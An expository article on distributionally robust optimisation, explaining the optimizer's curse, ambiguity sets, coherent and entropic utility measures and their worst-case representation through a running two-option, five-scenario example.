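# Distributionally robust optimisation with coherent risk measures: the penalty for uncertainty and the utility it costs

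## Choosing from a sample of payoffs

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing among options when both their payoffs and the probabilities of those payoffs are uncertain. The decision maker specifies a set of probability distributions, works out each option's lowest expected payoff over that set, and picks the option for which this figure is highest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Economists arrived at a similar rule through a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. He offered a bet on either an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or an urn with the two colours in unknown proportion. Many people prefer the known urn, even though the other may offer odds as good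 or better. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised that preference as maxmin expected utility, a theory in which an agent judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

### Payoffs, scenarios and two distributions

A random payoff is a number that depends on something the decision maker neither controls nor knows in advance, such as next week's demand. Utility measures how good a payoff is for the decision maker. Given a distribution over what might happen, the expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

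In practice the decision maker has data in place of the distribution. Suppose the data consist of K scenarios, each of which fixes what every available option would pay. The *empirical distribution* P gives each scenario probability 1/K. The *true distribution* T is the unknown one that generated the scenarios, and the usual assumption, which Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, also make, is that the scenarios are independent draws from it. Every option then has two expected utilities:

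- its *empirical value*, the plain average of its K observed payoffs;
- its *true value*, its expected utility under T.

Only the empirical value can be computed, so the standard procedure is to replace T with P and maximise the empirical value. This is called sample average approximation.

Take two options and five scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Empirical value |
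|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Option B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Option B always pays 0.35, so its true value is 0.35. Option A has the higher sample average, so someone who maximises the empirical value chooses it.

A's lead of 0.05 is small compared with the noise. Its five payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so their average has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.14, nearly three times the lead. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes less about the shape of the distribution, leads to the same conclusion. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the version in *Sample Average Approximation of Risk Functionals*, by Jin, Krätschmer and Laeven, bounds the probability that the mean of K payoffs differs from the true mean by ε or more at 2·exp(−Kε²). With K = 5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 1.98,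 which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering it to 5 per cent takes about 1,480 scenarios, or half that with a sharper version of the inequality.

All formulas here use utility. Much of the literature, including the work of Kuhn and colleagues and of Sadana and colleagues, uses losses instead, so the robust decision maker minimises the highest expected loss. Setting utility equal to minus the loss turns this into maximising the lowest expected utility. An upper bound on loss becomes a lower bound on utility, convex functions become concave, and an estimate that understates risk becomes one that overstates value.

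### The same choice inside a game

The payoffs in the table might depend on other people. In a game, each *player* has a list of *actions*, and each player's utility depends on everyone's actions. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, with the probabilities adding to one. A *pure strategy* is the special case in which the player takes one action for certain. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any other, given the other players' strategies.

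Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures*, study games in which the players have K sampled payoff tables. The players are uncertain about the payoff from each combination of actions, which is determined outside the game, but each takes the others' mixed strategies as given. Within each scenario, a player can therefore average the payoff from each action over what the others might do, which leaves one number for each action in each scenario. If an opponent plays left or right with equal probability, and in scenario 5 action A gives 1.0 against left and 0.6 against right, then A's entry for scenario 5 is 0.8. Filling in the other scenarios the same way can reproduce the table above, and the player then faces an ordinary decision problem.

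Mixing actions adds intermediate rows of payoffs. Playing A and B with probability one half each yields 0.175, 0.275, 0.375, 0.475 and 0.575 across the five scenarios. The empirical value is 0.375, halfway between A's 0.40 and B's 0.35. Because a mixture's empirical value is always a weighted average of its actions' values, no mixture can beat the best single action, and here the best response by sample average is A alone. This averaging no longer applies once several players use robust values. The reduction to choosing from a sample of payoffs holds only while the other players keep their strategies fixed, because A's row changes if the opponent plays right more often.

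### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A sample can be misleading even when it contains nothing bizarre. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) describes a retailer who sets an order quantity from past sales. After an unusually slow year, the retailer orders too little and runs out of stock in a week of normal demand.

For any one option, errors of this sort cancel over repeated samples, so the empirical value is an unbiased estimate of the true value. Picking the option with the highest empirical value biases the estimate upwards, because an option comes out on top partly by being good and partly through favourable sampled scenarios, and that luck does not recur. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. Kuhn and colleagues list other names that different fields use for it or for close relatives: optimisation bias, error maximisation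 and, in machine learning, overfitting.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in three lines. Write V for empirical value and μ for true value. Let i* be the option with the highest V and i′ the option with the highest μ. Then

V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(i*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′).

The left inequality holds because no option has a true value above μ(i′), and the right one because no option has an empirical value above V(i*). The last expression averages to zero over all possible samples, because the estimates are unbiased and i′ does not depend on the sample. The first expression therefore averages to at least zero, so the chosen option's empirical value equals or overstates its true value on average. The argument does not require any other assumption about the estimates, such as normal errors or independence between options.

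The size of the overstatement depends on how many options compete and how similar they are. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case, in which three options all have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. It grows because each additional option adds another chance of a large positive error, but each increase is smaller than the last.

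Equal true values are the worst case. When the three true values lie a distance Δ apart, the best option wins more often on merit and the overstatement shrinks. The original paper made it shrink too fast. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, reported an error in their simulation and issued new figures, from which these rows come:

| Gap Δ between true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Expected overstatement | Probability of choosing the best option |
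|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a gap of 1.0, the uncorrected figure was 0.22, less than half the correct value. Reproductions of the paper still contain the old numbers.

The bias also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler take two equally good options, each of whose estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, because only one of the two estimates has to be too high. If the errors always agree, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias vanishes. When all options are evaluated on the same K scenarios, their errors are likely to agree to some extent, since a run of good years raises the estimate of every option that does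 well in good years.

B has no error, so A and B share none. Suppose A's true value were also 0.35, and treat the error in its sample average as normal with a standard error of 0.14. A would then beat B in half of all samples, and in those samples its empirical value would average about 0.46. An empirical value of 0.40 is therefore quite compatible with A being no better than B, or somewhat worse.

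Researchers take less account of this than one might expect. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from a data-driven policy. All but two estimated those gains by using a fitted model to fill in outcomes that nobody had observed. The three then built a synthetic version of a well-known problem, assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method reported gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22 to 75 per cent. The method behind those estimates can therefore report gains of this size when there are none, though this does not show that the real gains are illusory. Their setting is also harsher than the five-scenario table, because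 their models carry systematic bias, which remains even when one half of the data picks the policy and the other half evaluates it. With a short list of options and a plain average for each, fresh data would give an unbiased value for whichever option won.

### Being disappointed and being wrong

An option can be the best choice even when its value is overstated. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate overstatement from bad choice with an identity. The winner's estimate minus its true value equals the estimate minus the best available true value, plus the *regret*, which is the true value forgone by not choosing the best option. Suppose A wins with an estimate of 0.40, but its true value is 0.30 and B's is 0.35. A's estimate is 0.10 too high. It exceeds B's true value by 0.05, and the regret from choosing A is the other 0.05. If A's true value is instead 0.37, its estimate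 is still 0.03 too high, but the regret is zero because A is the better option.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments whose outcomes were equally variable. The best correction for estimating the winner's value depended on how far apart the treatments were. Picking the treatment with the higher average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed. This is a serious objection to any method meant to improve decisions merely by making estimates less optimistic. Subtracting 0.1 from every option's value lowers the forecasts but doesn't change the ranking. A penalty can change the choice only if it is larger for some options than for others, and it can improve the choice only if it is largest for the options whose empirical values are most likely to be too high. Averages of variable payoffs are noisy, so there is more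 reason to suspect that the values of options like A are too high, but A is still the better single guess based on the five scenarios.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

The robust alternative treats P as only one of many distributions that could have produced the data. The decision maker collects the distributions worth guarding against into an *ambiguity set* U, gives each option a *robust value* equal to its lowest expected utility over U, and chooses the option with the highest robust value. According to Sadana and colleagues, practitioners widely use this method to counter the optimistic bias that comes from maximising a sample average.

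The robust value depends on the size of U. If U contains only P, the robust value is the empirical value. If U contains every distribution over the five scenarios, the worst one for A puts all its weight on scenario 1, so A is worth 0. This is classical robust optimisation, which judges an option by its worst case and, as Kuhn and colleagues note, can be too conservative to be useful. Scarf's approach admits every distribution with a given mean and variance, including implausible ones that a decent data set would rule out. More recent work therefore often takes U to be a neighbourhood of P whose radius can shrink as data accumulate.

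Let U contain every distribution reachable from P by moving at most ten percentage points of probability between scenarios. The worst case for A moves ten points from scenario 5, where A yields 0.8, to scenario 1, where it yields nothing. This lowers A's expected utility by 0.08, to 0.32. B yields the same in every scenario, so its expected utility stays at 0.35 and it becomes the robust choice. A shift of 6.25 points would be enough to make their expected utilities equal.

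We can read the 0.08 as a penalty on A for the decision maker's ignorance of T. Coherent utility measures give such penalties directly, often by a short formula, and each measure equals a worst-case average over some ambiguity set. A moderate penalty will switch the preference from A to B under these measures too.

Switching from A to B out of caution loses 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 under P, which can be calculated from the table. Under T, the loss is A's true value minus 0.35. If A's true value is 0.45, the switch loses 0.10, but if it is 0.30, the switch gains 0.05. The same five scenarios could have come from either case, so nobody can tell from the sample alone whether the switch raises or lowers true utility.

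## Coherent utility measures and their worst-case form

The five scenarios give no reason to move ten percentage points of probability rather than some other amount. Another approach is to list the properties that a cautious valuation of a random payoff should have, then find the rules that have them. Four properties define a *coherent utility measure*.

### Four axioms

Let X and Y be random payoffs, and let ρ be a rule that turns each of them into a single number. In the utility form that Gangwani and Sinha use, ρ is coherent if it satisfies

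- concavity: ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1;
- monotonicity: if Y pays at least as much as X in every scenario, then ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X);
- translation equivariance: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a for every constant a;
- positive homogeneity: ρ(tX) = tρ(X) for every t > 0.

The sample average satisfies all four, and so does the rule that values an option at its lowest payoff. Several familiar rules do not.

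Concavity means that a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their separate values, so diversification is never penalised. Rules based on quantiles violate concavity. Suppose someone ignores the worst of five equally likely outcomes and values each option at its second-lowest payoff. An option that pays 0 in scenario 1 and 1 in the others is worth 1, and so is an option that pays 0 in scenario 2 and 1 in the others. Half of each pays 0.5 in both of those scenarios, so the blend is worth only 0.5. This rule is Value at Risk with the sign reversed. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes Value at Risk as the most common risk measure in practice. The rule also disregards how bad the ignored outcomes are, so the option that pays 0 in scenario 1 would still be worth 1 if it paid −1,000 there.

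The mean minus the standard deviation violates monotonicity. Under this rule, an option that never pays anything is worth 0. Adding a prize of 1 in scenario 5 raises the mean to 0.2 but the standard deviation to 0.4, so the value falls to −0.2. This happens because the standard deviation counts a windfall as risk. Harry Markowitz's mean–variance rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, also violates monotonicity in this example when the multiple exceeds 1.25.

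Translation equivariance requires that adding a sure payment to an option raise its value by exactly that amount, whatever else the option pays. Consider someone who values a gamble at the certain payoff with the same expected square root, a standard way to model dislike of risk. A gamble on 0 or 1 with equal odds has an expected square root of 0.5, so it is worth 0.25. If both outcomes rise by 1, the value rises to about 1.46, where the axiom requires 1.25, because the risk matters less to someone guaranteed at least 1. This is reasonable behaviour for sums of money, which is an objection to the axiom. The objection is weaker when the payoffs are utilities, since the utility scale already reflects the diminishing value of money.

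Under positive homogeneity, doubling every payoff doubles the value, so a change of units never changes a ranking. This is the most disputed of the four axioms, and the entropic measure, worked out later, violates it. Positive homogeneity and concavity imply superadditivity, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so two payoffs are worth at least as much together as separately.

The axioms come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed them as desirable properties for any measure of risk, and used them to examine the margin system SPAN, the rules of American securities regulators and quantile-based methods. In that setting, a position is acceptable if ρ(X) is at least zero. By translation equivariance, a position with ρ(X) = −3 becomes acceptable once its owner adds 3 in cash, and that amount is the position's risk. A coherent risk measure is thus a coherent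 utility measure with a minus sign in front.

### Why every coherent measure is a lowest average

The axioms do not mention probabilities. Probabilities enter through a representation theorem, of which Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004), in *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, proved a general version that appeared in a journal in 2006. Gangwani and Sinha restate it for utilities. A rule ρ is coherent if and only if

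ρ(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q in U },

where U is the set of all distributions Q with E_Q[X] ≥ ρ(X) for every payoff X. On infinite spaces the theorem needs a continuity condition, and the minimum may be a limit that no single Q attains. With K scenarios neither complication arises, and Lüthi and Doege (2005) point out that elementary convex analysis is then enough.

In the finite case, an option is a list of K payoffs, x₁ to x_K. A distribution Q is a list of K nonnegative weights, q₁ to q_K, that add to one. The expectation E_Q[X] is the weighted average q₁x₁ + … + q_Kx_K. In P, every weight is 1/K.

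One direction of the theorem is easy. Let U be any closed set of such lists, and define ρ(X) as the lowest weighted average of X over U. Because no weight is negative, raising some payoffs cannot lower any of the averages, including the lowest. Because the weights add to one, adding a to every payoff adds a to every average. Multiplying every payoff by t multiplies every average by t. For concavity, the average of the blend λX + (1−λ)Y under any Q in U is λE_Q[X] + (1−λ)E_Q[Y]. This is at least λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y), since neither expectation can be below its own minimum over U. The bound holds for the Q that is worst for the blend, so ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) is at least λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y).

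To prove the converse, we must derive the weights from the axioms alone. Let S be the set of payoff lists with ρ(X) ≥ 0, the acceptable positions of the finance example, and treat each list as a point in K-dimensional space. Because ρ is concave and homogeneous, S is a convex cone, meaning it contains every weighted average and every positive multiple of its points. Homogeneity also gives ρ(0) = 0, so by monotonicity S contains every list without negative entries.

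For any option X, subtracting its value ρ(X) from each of its payoffs gives a new list Y = X − ρ(X), which has value zero by translation equivariance. Y lies on the edge of S, because subtracting any more from every payoff would make its value negative. Every edge point of a convex set lies on a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that has the whole set on one side. Since S is a cone, this surface also passes through the origin. This means there are weights w₁ to w_K, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of payoffs is zero at Y and at least zero everywhere in S.

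The list that is 1 in scenario k and 0 elsewhere belongs to S, so w_k cannot be negative. Dividing each weight by their total therefore gives a distribution Q. For any option Z, the list Z − ρ(Z) belongs to S, so its average under Q is at least zero. Hence E_Q[Z] ≥ ρ(Z), which places Q in U. The average of Y under Q is exactly zero, so E_Q[X] = ρ(X). No member of U can give X a lower average, by the definition of U, which completes the proof.

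When the ambiguity set lets ten percentage points of probability move, the worst Q for option A is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which gives the robust value of 0.32 from the earlier example. The worst Q differs between options. Let option A′ pay A's five payoffs in reverse order, from 0.8 down to 0. Its worst Q is (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), which also gives a robust value of 0.32. A mixture of half A and half A′ pays 0.4 in every scenario, so its robust value is 0.4. The mixture beats both options because a distribution that is bad for A is good for A′. No mixture could beat the best single option under the empirical value.

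A coherent ρ need not be cautious. The rule that values every option at its payoff in scenario 5 satisfies all four axioms, with a U that contains only the distribution (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and it values A at 0.8. This rule is excluded if we also require ρ to depend only on the distribution of payoffs under P, which Föllmer and Weber call law-invariance. With K equally likely scenarios, a law-invariant ρ does not depend on the order in which the payoffs appear. If U contains one list of weights, it must then contain the same weights in every other order. U is convex, so it also contains the average of all those lists, which is 1/K in every position. This average is P, so the robust value cannot exceed the empirical value. Mean-semideviation and CVaR are both law-invariant.

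### The same object in statistics, betting and economics

Peter Huber's textbook *Robust Statistics* (1981) already contained the theorem for finitely many scenarios. Statisticians had begun to use sets of distributions because their models are only approximately right, and in 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen had worked out how to test one set against another. But "robust" has another meaning in statistics. Frank Hampel called an estimate robust if it barely moves when the distribution of the data changes a little. The median is robust in this sense, but the mean is not. Föllmer and Weber report that Value at Risk is also robust in Hampel's sense, while convex measures that depend only on the payoff distribution are not, because they are designed to respond to extreme losses. A choice that guards against many distributions can therefore still depend heavily on one extreme observation.

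Peter Walley reached the same object in 1991 through betting, in a theory of *imprecise probability*. Earlier Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti held that a rational agent has one fair price for any gamble, at which the agent would either buy or sell it. Walley allowed two prices for a gamble, the *lower prevision*, which is the highest price at which the agent will buy it, and the *upper prevision*, which is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, motivate the gap with a borrowed example: nobody has evidence that would fix an exact betting rate on whether 24 men in Bulgaria are standing on their heads right now. With the ten-point ambiguity set, an agent would buy option A for up to 0.32, sell it for 0.48 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

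Walley has three conditions for a coherent lower prevision, one fewer than the four axioms. In terms of utility, a gamble's price must be at least its lowest payoff, scale with its payoffs, and be superadditive. These conditions imply monotonicity and translation equivariance, so coherent lower previsions and coherent utility measures are the same on bounded payoffs. De Finetti's single price is the case in which U contains one distribution.

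Fröhlich and Williamson also distinguish two reasons for using a set of distributions. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, the ambiguity is part of the problem. An engineer with a finite data set faces an ordinary problem of risk, but has good reason to think that the empirical distribution is not exactly the true one, and so introduces a set of distributions on purpose. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity". The decision maker with five scenarios is in the same situation and uses U as a tool rather than a description of beliefs, so a particular size of U needs some justification from the results it gives.

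Economists took choices as their starting point. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, assume only that an agent ranks options, and derive both a utility function and a set of distributions from the ranking. Most of their axioms are standard: the agent can compare any two options, the comparisons are transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Two axioms are particular to the theory:

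- *Certainty-independence*. If the agent prefers f to g, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payoff.
- *Uncertainty aversion*. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urns show what these axioms permit. Suppose an agent values each bet by its worst case over every share of red balls in the unknown urn from 30 to 70 per cent. With a prize of 1, a bet on either red or blue is worth 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so this mixture is worth 0.5. The independence axiom of classical expected utility theory requires preferences to survive mixing with any option, not just a sure one, so under it the coin toss would be worth no more than either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom ignores hedging.

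The behavioural axioms correspond closely to the formal ones. Uncertainty aversion leads to concavity. Certainty-independence leads to homogeneity and translation equivariance, because mixing an option with a sure zero scales its utilities down, and mixing it with any other sure amount also shifts them. The agent therefore maximises a coherent utility measure, and the closed convex set of distributions behind it is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. This set summarises how the agent chooses, so a wide set may reflect either poor information or a strong dislike of poor information, and we cannot tell which from the agent's ranking of options alone.

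*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) uses one set of distributions to model two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, which requires higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the agent that it is wrong, and the maxmin rule meets this standard. With the ten-point set, option A's expected utility runs from 0.32 to 0.48, and B's is 0.35 throughout. Choosing B is subjectively rational, but a colleague who prefers A can cite distributions in U under which A has the higher expected utility.

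Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, dispute that ambiguity aversion is rational, objecting that it leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Ellsberg's unknown urn illustrates the aversion to information. A bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is blue. It wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so the agent who guards against any share of red balls from 30 to 70 per cent values it at 0.5 and would refuse to swap it for a sure 0.4. If someone reveals the coin, the bet becomes a bet on red after heads or on blue after tails. Each is worth 0.3 to the agent, who would now take the 0.4 either way. An agent who foresees this change of mind has a reason to turn down free information, and even to pay to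 avoid it.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that such implications come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the example, the coin hedges the urn only until it lands. The agent can then stick to the original plan and keep the bet, or reassess the bet by what may still happen, but an agent who dislikes ambiguity cannot always do both. This explains the behaviour but does not make it harmless. The conflict does not arise for a single choice from a fixed sample, because no information arrives between the valuation and the choice. It could arise for a decision maker who collects scenarios in stages and updates U after each stage.

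### Two meanings of "penalty"

The penalty of 0.08 under the ten-point set is a property of option A. Much of the literature also uses "penalty" for a number α(Q) that is assigned to a distribution Q and sets how seriously to take Q, so "cost" is a safer name for α(Q).

Costs appear when homogeneity goes. Föllmer and Weber credit several groups with proposing, between 2000 and 2002, the wider class of *convex* measures, which keep the other three axioms. In utility form these measures are

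ρ(X) = min { E_Q[X] + α(Q) : all distributions Q }.

A distribution with a low penalty counts almost fully as a possible worst case, while one with a high penalty determines the value only if the option does very badly under it. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini arrived at the same formula in 2006 by weakening Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. The resulting *variational preferences* correspond to convex measures, just as maxmin expected utility corresponds to coherent ones.

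Ruszczyński and Shapiro's proof shows what each axiom contributes. Concavity and continuity are enough to write ρ(X) as the minimum, over lists of weights Q, of the weighted sum E_Q[X] plus a penalty for Q. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones. The penalty for Q is the largest value of ρ(X) − E_Q[X] over all payoffs X.

If some weight is negative, consider an option that pays a large amount M in that scenario and nothing elsewhere. By monotonicity, its value is at least ρ(0), but its weighted sum goes to minus infinity as M grows, so the penalty α is infinite. If the weights don't add to one, the penalty is also infinite, because translation equivariance lets us increase the difference without limit by adding ever larger positive or negative constants to a payoff. So only probability distributions can have a finite penalty. Homogeneity then makes the penalty of each distribution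 Q either zero or infinite. If ρ(X) − E_Q[X] is positive for some X, scaling X up increases the difference without limit, so the penalty is infinite. Otherwise it is zero. *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning* (Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet, 2019) states that, for finitely many scenarios, a convex measure is coherent exactly when α is zero on a nonempty closed convex set U of distributions and infinite everywhere else.

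The *entropic measure* is convex but not coherent. Its formula is

ρ(X) = −θ log E_P[exp(−X/θ)],

where θ is a positive number on the same scale as the payoffs, and a smaller θ means more caution. The cost it attaches to Q is θ times the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, the sum of q_k log(Kq_k) over the scenarios, which is zero at P and grows as Q moves away.

With θ = 2/3, option A is worth about 0.341, which is 0.059 less than its empirical value. The distribution that attains the minimum has weights of roughly 0.33, 0.25, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10. A's expected payoff under this distribution is 0.284, and the penalty for using such a skewed distribution adds back 0.057.

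Changing the stakes while θ stays fixed brings out the difference from a coherent measure:

| Stakes | A's empirical value | A's entropic value | Entropic reduction | A's robust value, ten-point set | Reduction, ten-point set | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.175 |
| As given | 0.40 | 0.341 | 0.059 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Double | 0.80 | 0.576 | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

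Doubling the payoffs doubles the coherent penalty but multiplies the entropic reduction by 3.8. In the entropic measure, a pessimistic distribution then lowers the expected payoff by twice as much while its relative-entropy term stays the same, so the minimum shifts to a more pessimistic distribution. For small payoffs the reduction is close to the variance divided by 2θ, and variance quadruples when payoffs double. Scaling can also change the choice, since the entropic measure favours A when payoffs are halved and B at their original size. The ten-point set favours B at every scale.

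Föllmer and Weber question homogeneity in finance because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. A bank that can absorb a loss of one million may not survive a loss of one billion. The argument is weaker for utilities, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, like classical expected utility theory, determines a utility function only up to the choice of zero point and unit. Doubling every utility therefore describes the same preferences. If doubling changes a rule's ranking, the ranking depends on an arbitrary unit, unless the decision maker rescales θ to match.

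### Outcomes missing from the sample

When P is the empirical distribution, Gangwani and Sinha's version of the theorem restricts U to distributions whose support lies inside that of P. Every Q in U therefore reweights the K observed scenarios and assigns zero weight to any outcome outside the sample. Two options with the same payoffs in the observed scenarios have the same robust value, even if their payoffs differ elsewhere.

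Suppose option D pays 0.5 in ordinary conditions and −10 in a disaster that has probability 0.1. Its true value is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. Five independent scenarios all miss the disaster with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In that case D's row in the table reads 0.5 five times. Every reweighting then gives an average of 0.5, so D has no penalty and beats B's 0.35. Even the most cautious rule, which values each option at its lowest observed payoff, puts D at 0.5 and A at 0. It therefore ranks D above A, even though A's variation is visible in the scenarios and D's disaster is not. Selling insurance against rare events has payoffs like D's, with a steady premium and an occasional very large loss.

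A larger sample reduces the problem slowly. The sample needs 29 scenarios to bring the chance of missing this disaster below 5 per cent, and 299 for a disaster of probability 0.01.

The axioms do not cause this problem, since they apply to any list of scenarios, observed or not. The decision maker can add a sixth scenario, in which D pays −10 and B still pays 0.35, and let U include distributions that give it some weight. A weight of 1.5 per cent is enough to lower D's value to about 0.34, below B's. But neither the −10 nor the 1.5 per cent comes from the data. Banking regulators have had to make judgements of this kind. Föllmer and Weber recount that, after the 2008 financial crisis, the British *Turner Review* criticised excessive reliance on a single model derived from past observations, and revised international banking rules introduced a "stressed" Value at Risk that draws on periods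 of severe market strain. Some ambiguity sets, built from certain distances between distributions, extend to payoffs outside the sample without anyone having to list them, though the choice of distance then determines which unseen payoffs count.

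## Splitting the robust value into a mean and a penalty

The ten-point ambiguity set lowers option A from an empirical value of 0.40 to a robust value of 0.32. The same subtraction works for any coherent measure ρ with ambiguity set U. The *penalty* of a payoff X is

R(X) = E_P[X] − ρ(X) = max { E_P[X] − E_Q[X] : Q in U }.

The second expression follows from the representation theorem, since subtracting the lowest average from a fixed number gives the largest difference. R(X) is therefore the most that X's expected utility can fall when some distribution in U replaces the empirical one. It has four properties:

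- R(X + a) = R(X), because a constant raises both expectations by the same amount.
- R(tX) = tR(X) for every t > 0, because both expectations scale with the payoff.
- R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), because a single Q has to serve for both payoffs on the left, while each term on the right has its own worst Q.
- R(X) ≥ 0 if P belongs to U, because choosing Q = P makes the difference zero.

The gap in the third property can be large. For example, option A and its reversal A′ each have a penalty of 0.08, but their sum has a penalty of zero. The fourth property can fail when P is not in U. If every option is valued at its payoff in scenario 5, U excludes P and A has a penalty of −0.40, which is a bonus.

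By translation equivariance, R(X) also equals −ρ(X − E_P[X]), so an option's penalty depends only on how its payoffs deviate from their mean. The penalty of −X is the amount by which a cautious seller's lowest price for X exceeds the mean of X. Fröhlich and Williamson call the gap between the buying and selling prices the degree of imprecision, and it equals R(X) + R(−X). For A under the ten-point set, the gap is 0.16 and each penalty is 0.08, but the two penalties need not be equal in general.

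### Which deviations give a coherent measure

One can also work in the other direction, by choosing a statistical measure of spread as R and subtracting it from the mean. In *Generalized deviations in risk analysis*, Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2006) worked out when the result is coherent. Their *deviation measures* have the first three properties in the list, and are zero for constants and positive for every payoff that varies.

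Subtracting such an R from the mean secures three of the four axioms at once. The mean moves with added constants and R ignores them, which gives translation equivariance. Both scale with the payoff, so the difference does too. Scaling and the third property together make R convex, so the mean minus R is concave. Only monotonicity can fail, and it holds exactly when R satisfies a condition that Rockafellar and colleagues name *lower range dominance*:

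R(X) ≤ E_P[X] − min X for every payoff X.

The penalty never exceeds the mean minus the lowest payoff, so an option's robust value is never below its lowest payoff.

First suppose ρ is monotone. Since X is at least the constant min X in every scenario, ρ(X) ≥ min X, and rearranging gives the condition. Conversely, suppose the condition holds and Y is at least X in every scenario. Since Y = X + (Y − X), superadditivity gives ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y − X). By the condition, ρ(Y − X) is at least the minimum of Y − X, which is at least zero. Hence ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X).

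Rockafellar and colleagues show that deviation measures with lower range dominance correspond one-to-one with coherent measures that value every varying payoff strictly below its mean. The word "strictly" excludes some coherent measures. For example, if U contains only distributions that move probability between scenarios 1 and 5, an option that pays the same in those two scenarios has no penalty, even if its payoffs vary across scenarios 2, 3 and 4. The measure is still coherent, but its R does not reflect some kinds of variation. To prevent this, U must allow a small move away from P in every direction.

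### What the weight γ does

A decision maker who finds the full penalty too heavy can multiply it by a *penalty weight* γ and value each option at E_P[X] − γR(X). Substituting the definition of R turns this into

(1 − γ)E_P[X] + γ min { E_Q[X] : Q in U },

which is the lowest expectation of X over all mixtures (1 − γ)P + γQ with Q in U. Each mixture lies a fraction γ of the way from P to Q. So for γ between 0 and 1, weighting the penalty is the same as shrinking the whole ambiguity set towards P while keeping its shape. The result is always coherent, because a mixture of two distributions is a distribution.

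Halving the penalty for the ten-point set gives the penalty for the five-point set. A's robust value is then 0.36, which is higher than B's 0.35. The two are equal at γ = 0.625, which corresponds to the same 6.25-point shift as before.

The penalty reaches the maximum that lower range dominance allows when U contains every distribution over the scenarios. R(X) is then the mean minus the lowest payoff, and the weighted rule gives (1 − γ) times the mean plus γ times the lowest payoff. A and B tie at γ = 0.125.

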